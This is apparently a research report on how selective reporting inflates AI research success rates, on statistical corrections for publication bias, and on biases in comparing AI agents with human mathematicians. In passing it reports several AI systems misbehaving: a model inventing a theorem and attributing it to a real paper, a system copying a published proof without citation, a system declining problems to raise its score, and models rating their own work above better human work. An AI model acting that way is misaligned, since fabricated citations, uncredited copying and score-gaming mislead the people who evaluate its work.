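A clear win needs almost no correction, but a narrow win needs a large one and leaves the winner's true score very uncertain. With the runner-up at 1,227, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that score runs from about 1,106 to 1,246. Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid method that is more precise but has a weaker guarantee. Its intervals are reliable on average across the candidates that might have won, but not necessarily for each one.

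These corrections require information about the losing candidates. In the example, the runner-up's score and the standard error are enough. If the candidates' errors are correlated, perhaps because they all took the same test, the analyst generally needs every candidate's score and the correlations between the errors. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to whole league tables, where high-ranked entries tend to look better than they are and low-ranked ones worse. But an analyst can't apply it to a table if developers have removed the losing variants.

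Even if we know only the number of candidates, we can put an upper limit on the average overestimate. The winner's luck can't exceed the best luck in the group, so the average overestimate is largest when all the candidates are equally good. For 27 variants with a standard error of 6.3 points, it is at most 13 points, however much the variants differ in quality.

A fresh rerun is simpler and requires no information about the other tries. The developer or an outsider measures the winner again and reports only the new result. For a proof, an outsider can rerun the search with a model that hasn't seen the solution, since checking the same argument again would add nothing. If the original success was one in 50 hidden tries and the true success rate is 2 per cent, ten new runs will all fail about 82 per cent of the time. Ten failures would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model's success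 rate on that problem is below about 26 per cent, and more failed runs would lower that limit.

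## How corrections performed when the hidden results were known

Researchers can test a correction for missing results only where they know what is missing. They have done so with a few collections of real studies and many simulated ones. The corrections did well on antidepressant trials and much worse on psychology studies.

### Antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the agency's files with the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients.

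The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published as failures. A reader of the journals would therefore have counted 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94 per cent, when the true rate was 38 in 74, or 51 per cent. The journals also overstated the drugs' average benefit by 32 per cent.

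The 11 disguised failures would have misled even a reader who knew a lot about the missing trials. Someone who knew there had been 74 trials might conclude that at least 48, or 65 per cent, had succeeded. Someone who knew the reporting probabilities (97 per cent for a success to be reported as a success, and 8 per cent for a failure to be reported as a failure) could divide the visible counts by them to estimate a success rate of 58 per cent. Both answers are too high because they treat every reported success as real. Aletheia's correct answers to unintended questions could mislead a reader in the same way.

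#### Recovering the average benefit

*Novel methods to deal with publication biases* (Moreno, Sutton and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a correction could recover the FDA's result from the journal articles alone. The correction relies on trials differing in size. A small trial has a large standard error, so it needs a large effect to reach significance. If journals prefer significant results, the small trials they publish will exaggerate the benefit most. The correction fits a line relating each trial's effect to its standard error, then extends the line to a standard error of zero, where there should be no exaggeration.

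Suppose that the average benefit is 0.43 in published trials with a standard error of 0.2, and 0.36 in those with a standard error of 0.1. The benefit falls by 0.07 when the standard error falls by 0.1, so a straight line through the two points reaches 0.29 at a standard error of zero.

The result was the same for the real trials. Shakil and Schimmack report in *Using the R-index to detect questionable research practices in SSRI studies* that the corrected benefit was 0.29 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.35. The journals' average was 0.41 and the FDA's was 0.31. The correction came closer to the FDA's figure than "trim and fill", an older method that adds imaginary studies to balance the lopsided published ones. In *Contour enhanced funnel plots for meta-analysis*, Palmer, Peters and colleagues (2009) repeat the original paper's warning that this single data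 set might not be typical.

Moreno and colleagues recovered an average effect, which for drug trials can be roughly converted into a hit rate. The median trial had about 148 patients, which gives a standard error of about 0.16 if half of them took the drug. If every trial were that size and the true benefit were the corrected 0.29, about 42 per cent of trials would reach significance. The uncorrected benefit of 0.41 would give 70 per cent. The FDA's figure was 51 per cent, so the corrected estimate is closer here too. But the conversion depends on knowing how much a trial's result varies by chance, which can't be learned from a list of solved conjectures.

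Shakil and Schimmack tried a different correction, the R-index, on effects and standard errors that they read off published graphs. The R-index takes the average chance of significance implied by the published effects and subtracts the amount by which the visible success rate exceeds that chance. For the journal articles, the visible rate was 86 per cent and the implied chance was 73 per cent, giving an index of 61 per cent. The success rate in the FDA data, read off the same way, was 53 per cent.

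#### Single drugs and newer drugs

Moreno and colleagues applied their correction to the pooled journal results for all 12 drugs, which showed severe asymmetry, the pattern their method needs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* examined each drug separately and found no visible sign for any of them that smaller trials reported larger benefits. Yet the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from zero for fluoxetine to 67 per cent for bupropion. An analyst who studied bupropion alone would have had little reason to suspect how much was missing.

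Reporting also changed over time. A 2022 update by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 trials without a positive result, or 47 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs by the update's slightly different count. The exaggeration of the average benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05. An analyst who applied the old 11 per cent to the seven visible failures would have estimated about 64 failures instead of 15.

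### Survey experiments with a complete list

*Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) covers 221 experiments from a programme that runs surveys for American social scientists. The programme approves each experiment before anyone knows its result, so its list includes the failures. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up, so much of the selection happened before any editor saw a paper.

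The study measured selective reporting directly but did not test a correction. Its list could supply the reporting probabilities that a selection model needs, but only for experiments of the same kind.

### Psychology experiments repeated on a large scale

Psychologists have no equivalent of the FDA's files, but groups of laboratories sometimes register a plan, repeat an experiment together and publish whatever they find. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) covers 15 topics that had both such a replication and a meta-analysis of earlier studies. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large as those in the replications, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 topics.

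They then tried three corrections, none of which improved the meta-analyses much. The three included a step-function selection model and PET-PEESE, a regression on standard errors similar to the one that had worked for antidepressants. *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations* makes a better case for PET-PEESE, noting that it anticipated the failure to replicate "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs out with use.

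#### Were the replications the right yardstick?

*The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) objects that Kvarven and colleagues blamed the corrections for a gap that may have had other causes. If the replications measured a somewhat different effect from the published studies, even a perfect correction would not have matched the replication results.

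To test whether publication bias could explain the whole gap between meta-analyses and replications, Lewis and colleagues assumed the worst possible bias. They discarded every significant result in the expected direction and averaged the rest. This lowered the average effect from 0.39 to 0.17 across the 13 topics where the method was usable and the original meta-analysis had found a larger effect than the replication. For eight of the 13, the remaining effect was still larger than in the replication. So publication bias can't explain the whole gap if reporting depends only on whether a result is significant and in the expected direction. If researchers also prefer to report the larger non-significant results, the true effects could be even lower.

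Small changes in method may explain some of the rest. One of the original experiments asked non-Muslim students in Britain to imagine meeting a British Muslim. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites kept Muslims as the other group, but prejudice against Muslims probably differs across the nine countries involved. Rerunning an AI model with a different budget or set-up would likewise measure a different hit rate.

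The meta-analyses still helped show which effects were larger, as their estimates correlated at 0.72 with the replication results. Lewis and colleagues' best-fitting line predicts the replication result by multiplying the meta-analytic estimate by 0.80 and subtracting 0.18, so an estimate of 0.40 becomes 0.14. An analyst could use such a line to correct estimates on new topics, though it is imprecise because it was fitted to only 15 points. Doing the same for AI would require many success-only records for which the true hit rates are also known.

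#### Social priming

Social priming is the claim that subtle cues can change people's behaviour without their noticing. A 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues pooled 862 results from 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37, which a step-function model reduced to 0.27. Schimmack reanalysed the data with a similar model and got 0.22 (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.24). Newer preregistered studies show no evidence of an effect.

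Schimmack considers that interval much too narrow. Using the range of reporting probabilities that z-curve allowed, he obtained average effects from 0.07 to 0.37, a wider range that still excludes zero. Here too, the corrected results from the older studies suggest an effect and the preregistered studies find none, though the preregistered studies may have tested weaker cues.

### Simulations with a known truth

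In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true effects and which results to hide. Carter and colleagues compared corrections in a large 2019 simulation study that varied the true effects, the number of studies and the strength of selective reporting. No correction did well under all conditions. They advised analysts to report results from several methods and to consider which conditions are plausible for the studies they are analyzing.

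Selection models did relatively well in such comparisons, but they often correct too little in practice. *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) explains that the simulations usually hide results by the same rule that the model assumes, so they show the best performance an analyst can expect.

Bartoš and colleagues show how much the assumed rule can matter. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense the future. An earlier version of the method used by Bartoš and colleagues assumed that journals favour significant results in either direction. It gave strong support for the effect, with the data about 98 times as probable if the effect existed as if it did not. After they added rules that favour only results in the expected direction, the ratio fell to 1.9, which is very weak evidence.

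#### A correction in the wrong direction

Schimmack simulated two literatures, each missing half of its non-significant results. In the first, every study had the same true effect, and every non-significant result had the same chance of being hidden. The step-function model estimated that non-significant results were 0.54 times as likely to be reported as significant ones, close to the true figure of 0.5.

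In the second case, the true effects averaged zero but were skewed, with a few large positive effects balancing many smaller negative ones. A study's chance of being reported also rose gradually with its statistical power instead of jumping at the significance threshold. The model now estimated that non-significant results were 1.2 times as likely to be reported as significant ones, which is the wrong direction.

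The uncorrected average effect was 0.13, and the correction raised it to 0.17, further from the true value of zero. The model assumed the effects followed a bell curve, but they were lopsided. The data contained more weak results than the curve predicted, so the model treated the surplus as selective reporting that favoured weak results. More data would not have helped, since the simulation already included over 2,000 significant results and the confidence interval, from 0.14 to 0.18, excluded zero.

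Schimmack then simulated 5,184 combinations of conditions. A third had no selection, and in the rest, selection typically hid a little under two-thirds of the non-significant results. The table gives each method's chance of detecting selection with 1,000 studies. "Uniform" means all non-significant results were equally likely to be hidden, and "graded" means the chance of being hidden varied with a study's power.

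| False positives among significant results | Step function, uniform | Step function, graded | Z-curve, uniform | Z-curve, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| 20% | 58% | 21% | 41% | 33% |
| 40% | 43% | 10% | 31% | 27% |
| 60% | 52% | 7% | 34% | 33% |

The step-function model's 95 per cent intervals contained the true amount of selection 94 per cent of the time when the true effects varied little, no significant result was a false positive, and selection was uniform. Over the full range of conditions, they did so only about half the time, compared with 97 per cent for z-curve. The comparison may favour z-curve, because Schimmack helped develop it and took the comparison's design from an earlier study that had validated z-curve's intervals.

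### Conditions for a successful correction

These tests point to five conditions that make a correction more likely to work. A success-only AI record meets few of them.

| Condition | Evidence from the tests | Success-only AI record |
|---|---|---|
| Many results | Asymmetry was visible in the pooled antidepressant trials but not for single drugs | Ten results in OpenAI's August announcement, 372 in October |
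| A measured outcome with known random error | Moreno and colleagues needed each trial's effect and standard error | Usually only "solved"; leaderboards give a time or score |
| Some visible failures | The step-function model typically had about 36% of non-significant results to work with | None, by definition |
| Similar true effects | The step-function model's intervals were reliable only when effects varied little | Chances of success range from near zero to near certainty |
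| A simple, stable reporting rule | Changing the assumed rule reversed the conclusion about Bem's experiments | Seldom stated, and it changes between announcements |

Meeting some of the conditions is not enough. The psychology studies had measured outcomes and some visible failures, but their effects varied and nobody knew the reporting rule. The NanoGPT leaderboard has a measured outcome and a clear reporting rule, but it shows no failures.

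Differences between attempts may be a bigger obstacle to detecting selection than a small number of results. Under the most favourable conditions in Schimmack's simulations, reducing the number of studies from 1,000 to 100 lowered the step-function model's chance of detecting selection from 95 to 77 per cent. Keeping all 1,000 studies but making a fifth of the significant results false positives lowered it to 58 per cent. AI developers who try a few solvable problems among many hopeless ones produce a more extreme mixture.

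Schimmack cites earlier simulations in which some tests could detect selection when all the non-significant results were missing, but became much weaker when even a tenth of those results were included. So a developer that publishes a few failures may make its record look more complete without giving analysts enough information to correct it.

### A test that could be run on an AI log

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of these corrections. Such a test would hide the failures in a complete log of AI attempts, give the rest to each method and compare its estimate with the known success rate. The nearest equivalent is the calculation from Astra's five resolved conjectures, which gave a success rate of 69 per cent per run when the true rate was about 7 per cent.

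Karpathy's *autoresearch* program could produce a suitable log in two or three days. The log would include a score for each completed experiment, so it would work for methods that need a measured outcome.

The tester would define what counts as an attempt and a hit before looking at the results, then hide failures in several ways. One version would hide them all, another would reveal a random tenth, and a third would reveal only near misses. A fourth would also hide the smallest improvements, as a developer might. Analysts who had not seen the full log would use the remaining results to estimate the hit rate, with a confidence interval. Repeating the random version 1,000 times would show how often the intervals contained the true rate.

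If the new log had 20 hits and 680 failures, like Karpathy's own session, revealing a random tenth of the failures would show about 68 of them. We can make some predictions from the methods' assumptions.

| Method | Information provided | Predicted hit rate (true rate 2.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20 hits, 68 failures | 23% |
| Division by the reporting probability | The same, and the fact that one failure in ten is visible | Usually between 2.3% and 3.7% |
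| Step function | Scores of the visible attempts | Accurate only if a bell curve fits all the scores |
| Z-curve | Hits with significant z-scores | At least 5% |
| Counting records, assuming equally good tries | 20 successive records | Less than one in ten million |
| Minimum from the total | 20 hits, 700 attempts | At least 2.9% |

The second method would work because the tester had told the analyst the reporting probability. An analyst who guessed that half the failures were reported would get 13 per cent.

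If a random tenth of the failures were visible, the step-function model's assumption about reporting would be correct, so the test would check only its assumption that scores follow a bell curve. That curve may fit badly, because a bad change can ruin training while a good one helps only slightly, and crashed runs may have no score. If only near misses were visible, the model would probably infer too few of the worse failures and overestimate the hit rate.

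Z-curve would overestimate the success rate even if everything else went well, because its estimate is capped at 20 attempts per success and the log would have 35. Counting records would underestimate it, because the method assumes that tries are independent and equally good, and 20 records would then imply hundreds of millions of attempts.

One could test the replication method on Epoch's record of Astra by treating one run on each conjecture as the original and another as the replication. But the estimate would depend almost entirely on three of the 68 conjectures (problems 1, 548 and 571), because only those gave different results when runs were repeated. Budgets also varied between runs.

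A test is easier than real life when the tester invents the reporting rule, as in the simulations. A laboratory could avoid this by giving outside analysts only the successes it had actually announced, collecting their estimates and then showing them its full log. Using logs from several fields would also help. Hiding failures in one log 1,000 times shows how an estimate varies with which failures happen to be hidden, but the problems and the agent stay the same each time.

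## Comparing agents with human researchers

Suppose human researchers and AI agents work on the same 100 problems. Each group solves half of them, and agents are as likely to solve a problem that humans solved as one that humans didn't. On average, both groups solve 25 problems, only humans solve another 25, only agents solve another 25, and neither group solves the remaining 25. The two groups are equally able, but a test that uses only some of the problems can make either one look far better.

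| Problems in the test | Number | Humans solve | Agents solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Those that humans left open | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Those that humans solved | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Choosing test problems by whether humans have solved them fixes the human score in advance, at 0 per cent for open problems and 100 per cent for solved ones, so the comparison doesn't measure human performance. If agents solve half of each set, a tester can accurately report that they solved half the problems humans had failed to solve, or only half of those humans had solved, depending on the set chosen.

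If humans and agents tend to find the same problems easy, the choice of problems also changes the agents' score. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, both groups solve 40, each group alone solves another ten, and nobody solves the remaining 40. Each group solves 50, but the agents score 20 per cent on the problems humans didn't solve and 80 per cent on the ones they did. For a fair comparison, a tester has to choose the problems before either group starts and have both groups try all of them.

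### Problems that humans left open

Every list of open problems is a test of the first kind. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent on FrontierMath Erdős, while humans scored zero because Bloom chose only problems that nobody had solved.

A human score of zero doesn't always mean that humans tried and failed. According to The Decoder, Tao warned that some old problems have never received a serious attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom reduced this ambiguity by choosing problems that have mostly received a lot of attention in recent decades. The human failures are therefore real, but the problems are probably also harder than average for agents.

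Researchers can also select for agents' successes when they choose which problems to study. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared public AI accounts of 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. The AI accounts put more emphasis on resolving the problem, by about one standard deviation of the human papers' scores, while the human papers put more emphasis on explaining methods and on questions for later research. But Ding chose problems on which an AI system had reported a solution or a substantial advance, and most of the human papers could at best describe partial progress. So some of the difference in emphasis would appear even if humans and AI systems wrote about their successes in the same way. Ding presents the results as differences between texts, not between abilities.

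### First Proof: problems that humans had solved

First Proof is a test of the second kind. Mathematicians have solved its problems but not yet published the solutions. The paper *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the first ten problems in February, describes proving such statements as the final and best-specified stage of research, when the question and the framework are already clear.

The second round, described in full in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), was much stricter than the first. Each contributor supplied a problem with a proof of at most eight pages, and another expert checked the proof. The contributors also recorded in advance how hard they thought their problems were. In April they tried the candidate problems on several AI models with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none of the ten that went into the test. The organisers dropped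 two other candidates, one because a model reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a paper that quickly led to the answer.

The organisers then ran four systems themselves. Each had 24 hours for all ten problems, with one try and no human help. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received the same short prompt for every problem. The other three were "harnesses", programs that call AI models many times and have them check one another's work. Two relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the third used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

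Thirty experts refereed the answers without knowing which system had written each one. Each answer had two or three referees. An answer passed if the editors rated it "essentially flawless" or in need of only minor revisions. A revision counted as minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could make it without anyone having to check the result.

| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
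|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 answers, 17 (44 per cent) passed. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems gave a passing answer, but no single system solved seven. The cost per passing answer ranged from about $23 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to over $1,000 for Momus, whose developers reported that technical faults had corrupted its run.

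ProofCouncil produced nothing on problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers. Its score was six out of nine or six out of ten, depending on whether that problem counts as an attempt. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would probably have passed problem 6, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the score as "six or seven". The organisers' press release for the third round implies seven.

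The answers varied greatly in quality. On problem 5, about an equation with random noise, ProofCouncil found a new argument that established a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did. All four systems failed on problem 4, which was in geometry. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor.

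#### What was the human score?

Nature reported that the AI models had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. But the organisers had chosen ten problems that the mathematicians had already solved, so the models could at best have tied with them.

No human took the same test. Each contributor solved their own problem, in their own field, without a deadline. The ten problems ranged from computability theory to von Neumann algebras, and a mathematician given 24 hours to attempt them all would probably have solved very few.

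The preliminary AI tests lowered the systems' combined score a little further. If the organisers had kept the two problems they dropped, and at least one system had solved each, the score would have been nine out of 12 (75 per cent) instead of seven out of 10 (70 per cent).

The systems did not have to do some of the hardest work. Four of the ten problems stated the result to prove, whereas the contributors had to find out what was true. The systems' developers also knew that every problem had a short solution. Sucharit Sarkar and colleagues spent two or three hours trying to prove a false statement before they looked for a counterexample, which became problem 7. The systems could make the same mistake when a problem left the answer open, and Momus tried to prove the wrong answer to problems 1 and 8.

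#### The third round

In October the systems came close to the human score. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine of ten new problems, and that GPT-6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36. Of the other systems, MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, built on a model that anyone can download, solved none. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

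This round deducted points for wrong proofs, so a system could score higher by not answering. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege declined five problems. It solved 30 per cent of the problems it was given but 60 per cent of those it answered. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling results from the second and third rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed.

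### Other biases and their directions

The choice of problems is only one source of bias in a comparison. The table lists the main ones and the side each favours.

| Source of bias | Favours |
|---|---|
| The test uses problems that humans left open | Agents |
| The test uses problems that humans solved | Humans |
| Organisers drop problems that AI models solved in advance | Humans |
| Nobody records the humans' failures | Humans |
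| Human task times come only from people who succeeded | Humans |
| Agents get many runs and humans get one effort | Agents |
| One side has a larger budget | That side |
| People guide the agents | Agents |
| Agents have seen the solution or a close relative of it | Agents |
| Only agents have to write a formal proof | Humans |
| Graders know who or what wrote the answer | Depends on the graders' views |

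#### Unrecorded human failures

Mathematical papers also record only successes. First Proof is unusual because some contributors described their failures. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy worked on the conjecture behind problem 6 in the summer of 2020 and proved only a special case. They returned to it for a few weeks in 2023 and realised they could prove more. The conjecture behind problem 2 had been open for almost 50 years, and Richard Schwartz worked on it on and off for about four years.

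These failures all come from people who eventually succeeded. A mathematician who gave up for good had no solution to contribute, so First Proof can't show how often mathematicians give up. Comparing an agent's complete log with the published human record would count all of the agent's failures but almost none of the humans'.

#### METR's successful baselines

The same problem arises in METR's "time horizon", a well-known measure of AI ability. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, version 1.1 (2026) bases the human time for most tasks on attempts by paid, skilled professionals. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed and leaves out those who fail.

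Suppose five people try a task. Two finish, after two and four hours, and three give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours, but this ignores the 24 hours that the other three spent without finishing. If everyone still working has the same chance of finishing each hour, the best estimate of the average time is the total time divided by the number of successes, which is (2 + 4 + 24) ÷ 2 = 15 hours. The median would then be about ten hours. For an agent that completes such tasks half the time, the geometric mean would give a time horizon of about three hours, when ten might be fairer.

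One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), agrees that counting people's failed attempts would make the measured times longer. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failed attempts raises the agents' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Excluding failures therefore matters for comparing agents with people but much less for measuring how fast agents improve.

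Two other features of the method make agents look better. METR thinks its times probably overestimate how long a professional would need in an ordinary job, because the people it hires don't know the background to the task. The best engineers would also be faster than those it hires. For the longest tasks, the human times are mostly estimates. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

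*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version, which METR published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and some that require judgement. In one of these, AI models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. To compare the models with human researchers, the same judges would have to rate designs from both without knowing which were which.

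The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time people need increases from two minutes to 30, but rises steadily after that. An agent whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours.

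First Proof offers an anecdotal example. Greene and McCoy estimate that they worked on their problem for four to five months in all, and two systems wrote flawless solutions to it. But no system solved problem 4, on which Larry Guth spent only about a third of two weeks' work.

#### Runs and budgets

If an agent solves a problem in 20 per cent of runs, it has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent runs. A researcher with a 50 per cent chance of solving it in one serious effort would look worse than the agent if the agent's failed runs went unreported. METR avoids this by running an agent six times on each task and estimating its chance of success from all the runs.

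Giving each side one run isn't clearly fair either, since a mathematician who works on a problem for a month may try and abandon dozens of ideas. Comparing what the two sides spent makes more sense. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 6 cost $11. At an assumed $100 an hour, four months of full-time work by one mathematician would cost about $64,000. Greene and McCoy may not have worked full-time, and they also had to discover what they could prove. Even so, the humans' budget was clearly hundreds or thousands of times larger. A test that gave both sides $11 would be just as uninformative, since that would buy less than seven minutes of the mathematician's time.

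#### Guidance and contamination

OpenAI's entry in the first round of First Proof shows how human help can become part of an AI result. The organisers published the problems for anyone to try. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry earlier strategies that had looked promising. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. They also asked for clearer versions of some proofs after hearing from experts. OpenAI believed that at least five of its ten answers were probably correct, but acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. Because of the human help, this result can't be compared with a score for the model working alone. From the second round on, the organisers ran all the systems themselves.

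Keeping the solutions secret prevented the systems from copying them, but related work was still available. For problem 2, Schwartz had adapted one of his published theorems so that nobody could apply it directly. Three systems passed by translating his published proof into the new setting. One followed parts of it line by line, including the labels, without citing it. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. For a fair comparison, the human would need the same access to the paper.

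#### Formal proofs and graders

FrontierMath Erdős requires agents to write their proofs in Lean, which human mathematicians almost never have to do before colleagues accept a proof. First Proof accepts ordinary proofs, but using human graders creates other problems.

Its referees knew that an AI system had written every answer, but not which system. A referee who distrusts AI may look harder for mistakes, while one who expects little of it may forgive bad writing. The rules were lenient about presentation, since referees had to pass any correct and comprehensible proof "however bad the exposition or citations". Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a journal would probably reject a human paper that borrowed from Schwartz as heavily as one of the passing answers did. The human proofs also had an advantage, because some contributors revised theirs after an expert read them. Mixing the human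 proofs in with the AI answers would have shown whether referees treated them alike, though many referees could probably have recognised the AI systems' style.

Referees also disagreed with one another. For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), researchers set aside one error-prone system's answers and kept only those on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of about 30 answers, 13 flawed and three correct. Some disagreements were only about whether a proof was flawless or needed minor revisions, which did not affect whether it passed.

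### Designs that avoid some of these biases

Random assignment removes several of the biases. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared research ideas from a language model with ideas from human experts. In an earlier study, reviewers who read only the proposals had judged the AI ideas more novel. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending more than 100 hours on average. Each wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

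The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and expected effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Researchers were assigned to ideas at random, so neither set of ideas systematically got the better researchers. Disappointing projects also stayed in the comparison, whereas a list of published papers would have left many of them out. But the study compares only ideas, because humans did the experiments for both sets. With 43 projects, it can't measure small differences precisely.

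METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead randomises which AI model people use. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task and the same hours, and the result is a running time, so even a poor attempt produces a number. The study compares two models used by people, but the same design could rank agents against people if METR added one group working without AI and another in which agents worked alone, with equal budgets.

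In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work, using the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

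Tasks from a research group's ordinary work are less likely to favour agents than a list of problems that humans couldn't solve. But the standard describes what Epoch expects of its employees, who sometimes fall short of it. To learn how far behind the models are, Epoch would have to give several employees the same tasks and information as the models and grade everyone's work blind. The models also rated their own output above better human work, so a comparison that used them as graders would probably favour agents.

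### Is there a human hit rate?

A human hit rate would make it possible to combine the two kinds of test. Let *h* be the share of problems that humans solve, *s* the agents' hit rate on those problems, and *o* their hit rate on the problems that humans left open. The agents' hit rate on all the problems is

*h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × *o*.

Agents do better than humans if this is greater than *h*, which happens when *h* is less than

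*o* ÷ (1 − *s* + *o*).

In the example of 100 problems, *s* and *o* are both 50 per cent, so the threshold is also 50 per cent. This equals the humans' hit rate, so the formula correctly shows a tie.

GPT-6 Astra has taken both kinds of test. Its *s* is 70 per cent in First Proof's third round, and its *o* is 2.9 per cent on FrontierMath Erdős. With these values, Astra would be ahead only if humans solved fewer than about 9 per cent of the problems. This is only an illustration, because the two sets of problems are very different. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose some of the hardest open problems he knew, while First Proof's problems had proofs of at most 12 pages. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 per cent of the easier conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences. An agent with that *o* and Astra's *s* would be ahead if humans solved fewer than 59 per cent.

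The comparison therefore depends heavily on *h*, which nobody has measured for research mathematics. The Erdős collection gives a rough idea. When Feng and colleagues wrote their paper on Aletheia, 41 per cent of the problems had been solved, nearly all by humans. The share would be higher among the problems that people seriously tried. The share of individual human attempts that succeeded must be far lower, because several people may have failed on a problem before someone solved it. Those attempts also took place over decades, while Astra had 72 hours.

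METR's original study, published in 2025, recorded human failures as well as successes on software and machine-learning tasks. Professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks (51 per cent) and 236 of 249 attempts at very short ones (95 per cent). *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that an agent's reliability at each task length should be compared with these human rates instead of with a fixed 50 per cent. If only half of the professionals complete a task, an agent that completes it half the time already matches them. METR gives the human rates less weight because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The 51 per cent therefore probably understates how often better-motivated professionals would succeed.

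These tasks also had known solutions, which research problems don't. Medicine does have success rates for real research. For example, the FDA considered 51 per cent of antidepressant trials positive. But that rate depends more on how well the drugs work than on the researchers' ability, and a company tests a drug on patients only after dropping many weaker candidates.

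## What laboratories would have to log

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training in late August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The announcement also described the company's work with an independent panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study. The panel asked the mathematical community how laboratories should release such results, and over 600 people replied. Eight days later, the panel published its recommendations in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A clear plurality of the respondents supported them.

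Two of the recommendations would help outsiders estimate a hit rate. For each result, a laboratory should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. If it releases many results at once, it should also explain how it chose the problems and report how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve.

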